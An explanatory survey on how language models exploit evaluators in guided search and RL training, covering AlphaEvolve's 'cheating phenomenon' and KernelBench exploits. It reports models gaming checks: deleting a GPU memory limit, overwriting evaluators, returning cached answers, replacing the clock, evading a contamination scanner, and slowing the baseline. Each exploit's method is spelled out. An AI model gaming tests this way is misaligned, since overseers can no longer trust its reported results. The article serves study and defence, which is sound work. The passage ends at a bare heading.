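# How language models exploit the evaluator in guided search, and what grammars and structured output prevent

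## Guided search, its evaluators, and how a high score can miss the goal

In guided search, a language model generates many candidate answers to a problem, and an automatic score determines which ones to keep, vary or extend. A candidate can be a program, a proof, a plan or an answer to a question. The procedure that scores it is called the evaluator, or the verifier if the result is only pass or fail. Researchers have used guided search to find new mathematical constructions and better database schedules. No person has to judge the candidates, which keeps costs low. But this also means that when a candidate scores well without doing what people wanted, the search may build on it for a long time before anyone notices.

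### The loop and its four forms

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide the loop into five parts in *Let the Barbarians In*. A prompt generator writes a request containing the problem and some earlier solutions, and a solution generator passes it to a model. The evaluator runs the result on a fixed set of workloads and scores it. Storage keeps the programs and their scores, and a selector chooses which ones go into the next prompt, relying almost entirely on what the evaluator recorded. Most of their ten case studies took a few hours and cost at most a few tens of dollars. According to Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *BRAPO*, the early system FunSearch used about a million samples, while recent systems use about a hundred evaluations per run.

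In best-of-N, the simplest form of guided search, the model answers the same request N times and the system returns the answer with the highest score. In tree search, the model proposes several next steps for a proof or a plan, the evaluator scores the partial results, and the search extends the high-scoring branches and drops the others. A flaw in the score can therefore misdirect the search before any proof or plan is complete.

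Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind. A language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the higher-scoring versions become the next programs to rewrite.

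These three methods leave the model's weights unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the scores to update them. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1. In the usual version, the model samples a group of responses to one prompt and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

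### Score and goal

S is the score the evaluator gives a candidate, and U is how well the candidate serves the intended goal, which is what the evaluator's builders wanted. An exploit is a candidate, or a feature of one, with high S and low U, regardless of why the model produced it.

During a search, S is visible but U mostly is not, because people would use U as the score if it were easy to compute. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that the RLVR objective depends only on the probability that the verifier accepts a response, so correct answers and accepted errors count the same. They also prove that no monitor with access only to the training record (prompts, responses, verdicts, and anything computed from these) can detect whether accepted errors exist, because the record has the same distribution either way. Sometimes S carries no information about the part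 of U that matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a verifier that checked only final answers ranked faithful explanations above unfaithful ones no better than chance.

Research on over-optimising a proxy for the goal predates most of these systems. Moya and colleagues report that Skalse and colleagues (2022) called a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy return but lowers the true one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) cites Gao and colleagues (2023) for the finding that best-of-N can pick responses that score highly on a reward model but not on the true objective. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines hacking more strictly, as the stretch of a search where average S keeps rising while average U falls, so a search can contain many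 exploits without any hacking in this sense.

### Where the gap comes from

The simplest way for a high score to miss the goal is for the evaluator to leave a requirement unchecked. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran evolutionary search on a transaction-scheduling benchmark. Each of its three workloads holds 100 transactions, and the score is a million divided by one plus the makespan, the total time the schedule takes. The validity check tests that no index in the returned list is repeated or out of place, but not that every transaction is on the list. The best program from one search strategy scheduled only one transaction per workload and scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled every transaction scored 4,386. The omission was harder to spot in the best program from a second strategy, which dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and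 completed the other two.

Numerical and sampling gaps arise when the evaluator tests the right property, but only at finitely many points, with finite precision or on a finite sample. Georgiev and colleagues mention verifiers that can be exploited because they replace a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a discrete version of it. With a sampling gap, a candidate can pass by luck. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) considers a search that keeps testing changes of no real benefit and promotes any that beats a threshold on the benchmark. Each useless change clears a threshold of strength Λ by luck with probability about e^(−Λ). If Λ stays a fixed fraction below the logarithm of the number of changes tested, the chance of at least one false promotion tends to 1 as the number of changes grows.

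A candidate may also be able to alter the measurement. In a task on placing models on GPUs, Cheng and colleagues let the language model rewrite the whole program file, and one rewrite deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit. The program caught the resulting error and continued without the limit. In the most extreme training result that Gupta and Joshi tabulate, the model could overwrite its evaluator, and the hacking rate reached 99.9% while the model solved 1.2% of the tasks.

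The last source is a wrong specification, where the evaluator measures something other than the goal, even without a bug or tampering. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. Success is so rare that researchers commonly train agents on the game's score instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Formal proof has the same weakness. The Lean proof checker can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

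These categories overlap. Dharna and colleagues use only two, a flawed reward and an under-constrained environment, and call the boundary between them fuzzy. One could also call the scheduling benchmark's missing coverage check a wrong specification. A workable test is whether the repair changes the objective. Adding a coverage check leaves the benchmark's objective unchanged, whereas repairing the NetHack reward means deciding again what to reward.

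### Why selection is enough

Guided search can return an exploit even when the model does not intend to cheat. Suppose that on some task 0.5% of the candidates a model produces contain an exploit that outscores every honest solution. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one such candidate appears among N is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^N. This is 4.9% for N = 10, 39% for N = 100, and 99.3% for N = 1,000. Whenever one appears, best-of-N returns it. The model is the same in all three cases, and only the number of draws changes. The same formula is usually used to show the benefit of drawing more samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), for example, uses it for the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct.

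Repeating the whole run also gives the search more chances to exploit the evaluator. In the scheduling study, two of the forty independent runs with the worst-affected strategy found the one-transaction trick. At that rate, the trick would appear in 5% of papers that report one run and about 14% of papers that report three. Oved and colleagues also conclude that more runs expose flaws that a small budget would miss.

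One of the two assumptions behind this calculation is that attempts are independent. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries, but the measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of them. Exploits presumably cluster in the same way. A 0.5% average over many tasks could mean that exploits are common on a few tasks and never occur on many others, so the calculation holds only for a single task with a known rate.

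The other assumption is that the exploit gets the top score. With a pass/fail verifier, it can only tie with correct solutions, so the outcome is less severe. Iyengar shows that if the system picks at random among accepted candidates, drawing more samples raises the success rate towards a ceiling equal to the verifier's precision. If 1% of candidates are correct and the verifier accepts all of them, along with 0.5% of the wrong ones, the submitted answer is right at most 67% of the time, regardless of the number of samples. The ceiling is lower on hard tasks because when correct answers are rare, a larger share of the accepted candidates is wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this: the more samples a task needs before one passes, the more likely it is that the pass is false.

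Numerical scores lie in between, and more sampling can help before it hurts. Yano and colleagues model best-of-N as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow bell curves, with correct answers higher on average but wrong answers more spread out. A correct answer then tends to win at small N because of the higher average, but a wrong one tends to win at large N because of the wider spread. The crossover comes at roughly N = exp(d²/(2e²)), where d is the gap between the means and e is the gap between the standard deviations. With d = 1, that is about 7 samples for e = 0.5 and about 260 for e = 0.3. Real scores need not follow bell curves, so the formula is a better guide to how d and e shift the crossover than to how many samples to draw.

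In evolutionary search, an exploit that best-of-N would only return becomes a parent, and the model receives its code as the example to improve. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, use a common setup in which several small populations, called islands, evolve side by side. With probability 0.7, the next parent comes from the top 20% of an island by score, which is a single program because an island holds at most five. The best programs also migrate to the next island at intervals.

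Ishibashi and colleagues used the task of packing 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii, for which the best valid result is about 2.636. Without a filter, the stronger of their two models produced programs that scored above ten billion. When a second agent reviewed every program, it flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs in one configuration and 16.6% in another, and none of the weaker model's. They warn that a single exploit can make the rest of a search meaningless. However, once they discarded the impossible scores, the stronger model's unfiltered runs also contained valid packings at 2.636. There were only two runs per configuration. The inheritance mechanism is hard to doubt, but how much it reduces legitimate progress is still an open question.

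In RLVR, training builds the exploit into the model's weights, and the exploit can become more frequent without making up a larger share of accepted answers. Say 10% of a model's answers to a prompt are correct, 1% are an exploit and the verifier rejects the rest. Training that scales up all accepted answers in proportion ends near 91% correct and 9% exploit. The exploit is then about nine times as frequent, but it is still one in eleven accepted answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* that the theoretical optimum of the standard objective behaves like this, as a filter on what the model already produced.

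Training differs from the filter because all prompts share the same weights. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, training makes that answer more likely on every prompt, and when the verifier rejects it, training makes it less likely on every prompt. Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of what the verifier accepted. When the verifier accepted each planted wrong answer on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the share ended at 16.0%, within the noise of the starting value, but tripling the learning rate raised it by 60 percentage points.

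Results for larger models are also mixed. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the verifier wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python", and the model's true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward, but the share of outputs that were wrong but passed did not grow over 800 steps. They interpret these results to mean that exploitation depends more on whether the model can find and reproduce what triggers a wrong acceptance than on how often the verifier errs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates on a tool-use benchmark of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, its variant tuned by reinforcement learning. This comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one pair of models.

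### Three places to intervene

People can restrict what the model is able to write. A grammar can mask every token that would break it during generation, and a restricted language can leave out file access or clocks. A cruder method is to let the model edit only a marked part of the program. Cheng and colleagues found exploits more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files, and confining its edits would have kept it from changing the GPU memory limit. Confined edits also reduce variety, so they advise returning to full rewrites when a search needs structurally different ideas. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) recommends enforcing the restriction in both the prompt and the code that applies the edits, after the model changed supposedly locked code at iteration 1,264 of a long run. None of these restrictions would have stopped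 the one-transaction schedule, because they all allow the model to write a short list.

Another place to intervene is between the model and the evaluator, by restricting which programs get through. A static check inspects the finished program before it runs and might, for example, reject any program that reads the system clock. The reviewing agent in the circle-packing study did a similar job after scoring, barring flagged programs from becoming parents. The reviewer used up part of the budget. The weaker model, which produced no exploits, did slightly worse with the reviewer, and Ishibashi and colleagues attribute this to its being able to try fewer programs.

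The evaluator itself can also be repaired, sometimes with a single line. Cheng and colleagues saw a program score well on a load-balancing task by giving zero weight to 97% of the components it was meant to balance, so they required at least one copy of each. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for such flaws before training starts by running a verifier on many test inputs. Repairs of this kind can preserve performance. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, hardened graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts with task success unchanged. But that audit did not train a model against the repaired graders, and only seven of the 58 studies in the survey tested a defence against learnable exploits during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

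## Mathematical constructions found by AlphaEvolve

Many open problems in mathematics involve finding the best object of some kind, such as the packing of circles with the largest total radius. Anyone can check such an object without trusting the program that found it. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, most of them of this kind. It matched the best known result on most of the 67 and beat it on several. In eleven dimensions, for example, it found 593 unit spheres that all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Checking can still be difficult, because many of the conditions an object must meet apply to infinitely many points.

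### Programs that search

The study usually uses search mode, in which the model writes a program that looks for a construction within a time limit such as 100 seconds, starting from the best construction found so far. The program's score is the score of the best construction it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of constructions.

Each model call can produce a program that tries many objects, so the search is far more likely to find a flaw in the evaluator than the number of model calls suggests. If one object in a million triggers a flaw in the score, a program that tries a million objects at random has a 63% chance of finding one. A program that searches for higher scores will probably have a better chance.

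The study also used a generalizer mode, in which a program must produce a construction for any size n and its score is an average over many sizes. This score can fail to measure the goal even when the evaluator has no bugs. One problem is to determine, for a set of N numbers modulo a prime, how small the larger of two collections can be, the sums of pairs or the products of pairs. AlphaEvolve found sets slightly better than the known bound of about N^(3/2) for primes near a billion. However, the problem is about large N, and Georgiev and colleagues think the advantage comes from the sizes they could test and fades as N grows.

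### Scores that were too good

Georgiev and colleagues use the term "cheating phenomenon" for AlphaEvolve's tendency to find loopholes in a problem's set-up. They encountered it on the first problem they tried, which concerns the overlap between a function and a shifted copy of itself, ∫f(x)f(x+t)dx. The problem is to find how large the smallest overlap can be for shifts t between 0 and 1, relative to the square of the function's total size. Mathematicians knew that the answer lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a function so irregular that the numerical estimates were wrong and produced an impossibly high score.

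If they tried again, they would accept only step functions with bounded heights and fixed step widths. The overlap of such a function with its shifted copy is piecewise linear in the shift, so its minimum can be found by checking a finite number of corners and endpoints. They did not return to that problem, but the same restriction worked on related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved all the earlier bounds. The functions can still be complicated, and one of the best has 50,000 steps.

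Another problem was to find how few triangles a large graph can have when it contains a given share ρ of all possible edges. Razborov had already proved that the answer is a curve made of arches. AlphaEvolve had to return 100 graphs, each giving a point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and gave higher scores for a smaller area underneath. But a straight line between two points on an arch passes below the arch. At ρ = 1/2 the smallest possible triangle density is 0, and at ρ = 2/3 it is 0.222, so a line between them gives 0.111 at ρ = 7/12, where the true value is 0.119. AlphaEvolve chose its points to cut off as much of the arches as possible, and its area was smaller than the area under Razborov's curve.

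The repair relies on the curve never falling as ρ grows and never rising more than three times as fast as ρ. From each point, the evaluator now drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve lies under all of these lines, so no choice of points can produce an area below the true one. AlphaEvolve then converged on the right curve. Georgiev and colleagues could spot the first mistake because they knew the answer, but on an open problem they might have mistaken the same score for a discovery.

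Surprising results can also be correct. On a question about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve failed to rule out some parameter values that Georgiev and colleagues had thought impossible because of an oversight in their own analysis. They turned the result into two conjectured inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

### A function checked at eleven points

A small example shows how such gaps arise and what closes them. Suppose the task is to make the integral of f over [0,1] as small as possible while f stays non-negative on the whole interval. The best honest answer is f = 0. Now suppose the evaluator checks only the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the search proposes

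f(x) = −A sin²(10πx).

At x = k/10 the sine is sin(kπ) = 0, so f passes all eleven checks. At x = 0.05 the sine is 1 and f falls to −A. Since sin² averages one half over the interval, the integral is −A/2, and the score improves without limit as A grows.

A finer grid does not help, because a higher-frequency sine is zero at all of its points too. Checking random points would detect the sine but could miss a narrow dip. A function that equals −A on an interval of width 0.001 and 0 elsewhere passes 1,000 random checks with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and a larger A compensates for the small width.

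Exact arithmetic alone makes the evaluator slightly easier to exploit. Floating-point arithmetic computes the sine of π as about 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 0, so a strict check might reject the sine function by accident, but with exact arithmetic the function passes. It helps when the evaluator uses exact arithmetic to decide whether the condition holds on the whole interval. If candidates must be polynomials with rational coefficients, Sturm's theorem gives the exact number of distinct roots in any interval. A polynomial cannot change sign without passing through a root, so the evaluator only has to test one point in each gap between neighbouring roots. The polynomial −A·x²(x−0.1)²…(x−1)² passes the eleven checks but fails this test at 0.05.

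Georgiev and colleagues tried two verifiers on a problem where the score depended on the last sign change of a function built from a polynomial. One used fast floating-point arithmetic, which they describe as leaky, and the other used rational arithmetic, which was slower but more reliable. Requiring exact values can also exclude valid answers. In a problem about points lying on lines, they allowed only points with integer coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, which ruled out some configurations.

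A bound on slope lets the evaluator rule out negative values between the checked points. If f cannot change faster than L per unit of x, it can fall at most 0.05L below its value at the nearest checked point, because every x lies within 0.05 of one. The evaluator can therefore require f ≥ 0.05L at each of the eleven points. With L = 10 the margin is 0.5, which excludes the sine function but also the correct answer, f = 0. Without the margin, the slope limit would still allow the sine function with A up to about 0.32. With 1,000 intervals the margin shrinks to 0.005, and the best function that passes is nearly optimal. The slope limit has to follow from the form of the candidate or from a proof, because a slope measured only at sample points could exceed the limit between them. In the triangle problem, the lines of slope 3 rely on a proven bound.

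The simplest fix is to require a step function. The program returns a list of heights, and f is non-negative exactly when every height is. Because f is constant on each step, checking the heights leaves no value unchecked, and the program cannot return the sine function. However, approximating a smooth function takes many steps, and a problem that involves derivatives needs another representation.

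### Tolerances, collapsed shapes and cheap judges

Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A computer search for a counterexample needs an evaluator that measures how close four distances are to being equal. The search can exploit this measure by crowding vertices together, since points in almost the same place are almost equally far from everything else. Georgiev and colleagues scaled each polygon to diameter 1 and divided the error by the square of its shortest side, so that a side of 0.001 multiplies the error by a million. With this penalty, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance from it, but found none with four.

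They took a similar precaution with seven infinite cylinders of equal radius that must all touch one another. Two nearly parallel cylinders may meet only very far away, where rounding errors are large, so the evaluator required every contact to lie inside a cube of side 100. AlphaEvolve reached an error of about 10⁻²³ in two hours. The result is still an approximation, but known techniques could produce a rigorous proof from it. For the spheres in eleven dimensions, simple mathematical results turn an arrangement with a small enough error into an exact one. One construction from a different problem received a formal proof in Lean, which is a stronger check than any numerical score.

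A small tolerance in the evaluator can change which result counts as a record. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, notes that evaluators for packing 26 circles into a square allow different amounts of overlap. AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows none, while that of OpenEvolve, another open-source version, allows a millionth. This lets each radius grow by half a millionth, which adds 0.000013 to the sum of the radii. The two best results listed in the paper differ by only 0.00000025. Wang and colleagues shrank their own circles slightly to meet the strict rule.

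Another error they describe was in the formula, so greater precision would not have helped. The goal was to keep the largest absolute value of a function's convolution with itself small, but AlphaEvolve's code found the largest value first and took the absolute value afterwards. If the convolution takes the values 1 and −3, the right answer is 3 and the code returns 1. Under the correct formula, the functions behind AlphaEvolve's bound of 1.4557 and the earlier human record of 1.4581 both score substantially worse. Georgiev and colleagues now list the two versions as separate problems, with a bound of 1.4688 for the one that takes the absolute value first.

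The study's list of loopholes also includes unreliable queries to cheap language models. AlphaEvolve's programs can call language models in its experiments on a function-guessing game and on logic puzzles in the style of Raymond Smullyan. If a score depends on a model's answer, a search can exploit the model's mistakes, and a wrong answer that the model usually rejects may still be accepted if the search submits it often enough. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer would make this less likely, but it would not help against wording that misleads the model every time.

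### Where the gains come from

Even a valid score may show little about what the search discovered. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) studied this with EvoTrace, a collection of 121 runs on 16 tasks by four open systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Each run lasted 100 iterations. A language model labeled every edit with one or more of nine types, the most common of which was changing numerical settings. Edits that added an outside library, made the code more efficient or changed the program's architecture were rarer but the most likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.6 times as high for edits that added a library, but there were only 104 of these, and this was the only label on which the model and human annotators did not agree well.

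Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical settings, with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program of the whole run. On one point-placement problem, the run had ended at 0.521, and tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. Much of the later search was therefore doing what a standard tuning method does more efficiently. I would not call this an exploit when the goal is a better packing, because how the program found the packing doesn't affect its quality. The method does matter when people cite the score as evidence of new algorithms.

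*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports ten circle-packing records, set for $27.72. The packings are real, and the site that keeps the records accepted them. But the simple solver the search started from had already beaten all ten old records. The sums of radii for the ten sizes rose by a total of about 2.59, of which the evolved programs contributed at most about 0.6.

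Pelleriti and colleagues found a clearer gap between score and goal on competitive programming tasks. They took the programs that had set new best public scores and ran them on the private tests that decide the contests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

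AlphaEvolve also has to work with finite samples outside mathematics. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used it in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from an existing design, and the score combined false alarms with missed attacks. One resulting probe outperformed the baseline designs, with a bootstrap probability above 0.95.

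Such a score can rise through luck. Kramár and colleagues found that the same design performs quite differently depending on the random seed used in training, so a search may select a design partly because its seed was lucky. They used different prompts for training, validation and testing, and they tested on kinds of input missing from training, such as very long conversations. Their methods still did little against attackers who adapt to the probe. Resisting such attackers is part of the goal, but a score on fixed data cannot measure it.

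### Google's countermeasures

Google offers AlphaEvolve to customers, and Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists ways to protect an evaluator. They address different sources of exploits.

| Countermeasure | Source of exploit | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the weight of a sub-score that the search pursues alone | Wrong specification | Imbalances that nobody notices |
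| Raise the penalty for breaking a constraint | Wrong specification | Gains that outgrow the penalty |
| Reject code that uses `sys`, `os`, `eval` and similar constructs | Altered measurement | Exploits written in ordinary arithmetic |
| Check that code outside the editable block is unchanged | Altered measurement | Anything inside the block |
| Keep the scoring code in a file the model cannot see | Altered measurement | Flaws that trial and error can find |
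| Run the program twice on the same input | Sampling gap (lucky random output) | Exploits that work every time |
| Look for runs that finish in microseconds | Sampling gap (stored answers) | Stored answers behind a delay |
| Fix the evaluator's random seeds | Sampling gap (lucky test conditions) | Programs fitted to those seeds |
| Test the winners on held-out data | Sampling gap | Flaws that both tests share |

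The sine function from the example would pass nearly all of these checks. It uses no forbidden construct, changes no other code and gives the same output twice. A penalty for negative values at the checked points would be zero. Only a held-out test with different points might catch it. Fixed seeds could even help a related exploit, because random test points that never change amount to an irregular grid. It is safer to fix the seeds during the search, so that scores are comparable, and to draw new ones for the final test.

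Hiding the scoring code has limits too, because scores alone can carry enough information to steer a search towards a mistake. In the triangle problem, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve only to find 100 lists of numbers, without saying what the problem was, and it still found the flaw in the straight lines.

If breaking a constraint adds 5 to the score and one unit to the penalty, it raises the net score when the penalty's weight is 3 and lowers it when the weight is 10. But if the gain has no upper limit and the penalty does, no weight is large enough. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this in a problem about packing squares by giving any invalid arrangement a score of minus infinity. However, such a hard rule gives the search no information about which invalid arrangements are nearly valid. For the cylinders, a smooth score based on distances worked faster and better than counting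 the pairs that touch. A reasonable compromise is to search with the smooth score and accept a result only after a strict check.

Whether a stored answer is an exploit depends on the task. In search mode, a program that prints an excellent packing is acceptable because the packing is the goal. In generalizer mode, the goal is a method that generalizes, so a stored answer is an exploit and the timing check makes sense.

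### Keeping the scorer away from the candidate

Several of Google's measures aim to prevent the program under test from influencing how the evaluator scores it. Wang and colleagues make each program save its solution to a file, which an evaluator in a separate, unchangeable file then reads. Sander uses a checker that shares no code with the solver. It recomputes the sum of the radii and shrinks the circles slightly to remove rounding errors. Preventing such influence is easy when the output is a list of circles, but harder when detailed information about failures would help the search.

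*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for that situation. A model called the evolver improves a harness, which is the code that gives a second model its instructions and tools. The second model stays the same and uses the harness to carry out search, office and general tasks. To diagnose failures, the evolver is allowed to read the full records of 160 validation tasks, including the expected answers, so it could easily write those answers into the harness.

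In the benchmark, the evolver can write only to the harness and a scratch folder. The second model works in a fresh folder with a read-only copy of the harness and a version of the task without answers. The scoring code stays on the host machine, outside both sandboxes. The final score comes from 448 other tasks, which run only after the harness is frozen, and the evolver gets no feedback from them. An answer copied from the validation tasks would therefore not help in the final test, even if the automatic scans of the harness code missed it.

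Separation does not stop a model from finding benchmark answers on the web, and Huang and colleagues could not switch off web access because the search tasks need it. They used a scanner to check tool outputs for known benchmark material, and a confirmed match sets the score for that attempt to zero. Since a model could paraphrase or encode what it found, a second AI system also reviewed the complete records of every run. It found that one of the nine evolvers, MiniMax M3, had evaded the scanner, and Huang and colleagues corrected that model's result. A language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, grades many of the benchmark answers. It runs on a separate machine, which protects its code, but it still reads answers from the system under test.

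## GPU kernels that look fast

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor, usually as thousands of threads that each compute a small part of the result. AI models spend most of their computing time in kernels, so a faster kernel for a common operation such as matrix multiplication makes them cheaper to train and run. Few people can write good kernels, and a computer can test and time one without human help, so kernels suit guided search well. But unlike a packing of circles, a kernel can affect how the evaluator measures it, because it runs on the same machine as the clock that times it, and often in the same process.

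Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* is a widely used benchmark with 250 tasks, from single operations to whole neural networks. Each task gives the model code in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and asks for kernels that do the same computation faster. The evaluator runs the PyTorch code and the candidate on the same random inputs and requires their outputs to agree within a small tolerance. It then times both. The speedup is the PyTorch time divided by the candidate's time.

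### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system that used evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. The announcement, quoted in Import AI (2025), cited speedups of 10 to 100 times. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and some speedups of 50 times or more. They also released over 17,000 kernels that they described as verified.

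Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speedups. By 24 February the company had issued a correction, reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company admitted that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in some cases.

The exploit relied on the fact that PyTorch keeps freed blocks of GPU memory and reuses them without erasing them. The evaluator ran the PyTorch code first, which left the correct answer in memory. A candidate could then allocate a block of the right size, receive the one that still held the answer, and return it without computing anything. The output matched, and the run took almost no time.

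The search could then build on such a kernel. Each prompt showed the models up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, so a kernel with the exploit would come last, as the best example. A kernel that does no work gets a speedup far above 1.52, so the exploit makes the largest speedups more doubtful than the median.

Sakana AI later built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) includes examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The new benchmark varies the test conditions more than KernelBench does and also covers the backward pass, the part of the computation needed for training. Sakana AI also added language models that filter out incorrect kernels before the hardware tests.

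### What the exploits defeat

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 15 publicly reported ways to exploit KernelBench. Some defeat the correctness check, some defeat the timer, and others avoid the task itself.

Besides reusing memory, a candidate can defeat the correctness check by overwriting its inputs. If the candidate runs first and sets every input to zero, the PyTorch code also computes its answer from zeros, and the two outputs match. Running the candidate first therefore stops it from finding the answer in memory but lets it change the inputs that the PyTorch code uses. The evaluator in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) instead runs the PyTorch code first and keeps its output in memory until the comparison is over, so no candidate can receive the memory block that holds the answer. Giving each program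 its own copy of the inputs would prevent a candidate from changing the ones the PyTorch code uses.

Other candidates are correct only on the test inputs. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard test used inputs between 0 and 1, so there was nothing to replace. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checks whether the input has the shape used in the test and, if so, returns it unchanged. Its reported speedup was 374x. The paper adds hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes the shortcut because it makes the inputs negative.

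Sometimes the tolerance is so wide that a candidate can pass without reading its input. Softmax turns a row of N numbers into N positive numbers that add up to 1, by dividing each exponential e^x by the sum of all the exponentials in the row. In KernelBench's softmax task, N is 393,216 and the inputs lie between 0 and 1. Each exponential is less than e and their sum is at least N, so no result can exceed e/N, or about 0.000007. The tolerance is 0.0001, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes, as Martínez and Sorensen (2026) point out in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*. The hidden tests would not catch this at this size, because tripling the inputs only raises the limit to e³/N, or about 0.00005, which is still within the tolerance. Checking that each row adds up to 1 would catch it.

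A similar shortcut works when the output is an average over random inputs. For two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, the mean squared difference is close to 1/6. With 100 million pairs, it typically differs from 1/6 by only 0.00002, so a kernel can return 1/6 without reading either list.

A GPU processes operations in queues called streams. If the timer marks the start and end only in the default stream, a candidate can avoid being timed by running its work in another stream. CUDA-L1, a paper on a kernel-writing system trained by reinforcement learning, reports this exploit in 82 of 250 runs. A candidate can also return an object that postpones the computation until the evaluator reads the values, after the timing has ended. If the evaluator repeats the same inputs to get a stable measurement, the candidate can store the first result and return it each time. Python also lets a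 program replace functions while it runs, so a candidate can replace the clock function with one that always returns zero.

Speedup is the PyTorch code's runtime divided by the kernel's, so an agent can also raise it by slowing down the PyTorch code. In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, an agent searched the running process for the PyTorch model and made it perform useless matrix multiplications before every timed call, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862x.

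The simplest way to avoid the task is to call the library function that the kernel was supposed to replace. Some candidates contain a genuine kernel but never call it. Whether using the library is an exploit depends on the goal. Someone who wants a fast system should use the library wherever it is fastest, but a benchmark of kernel-writing ability should not reward doing so.

Calling the same library as the baseline should give no speedup, but a KernelBench candidate could get one by turning on TF32, a mode on NVIDIA GPUs that multiplies matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. The standard baseline left it off. When Zhang and colleagues turned it on for the baseline and added their hidden tests, the average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. On tasks that chain several operations, the fairer baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden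 tests lowered it by only another 0.03. A slow baseline may therefore distort an average more than the most spectacular exploits do.

### Rules, speed limits and judges

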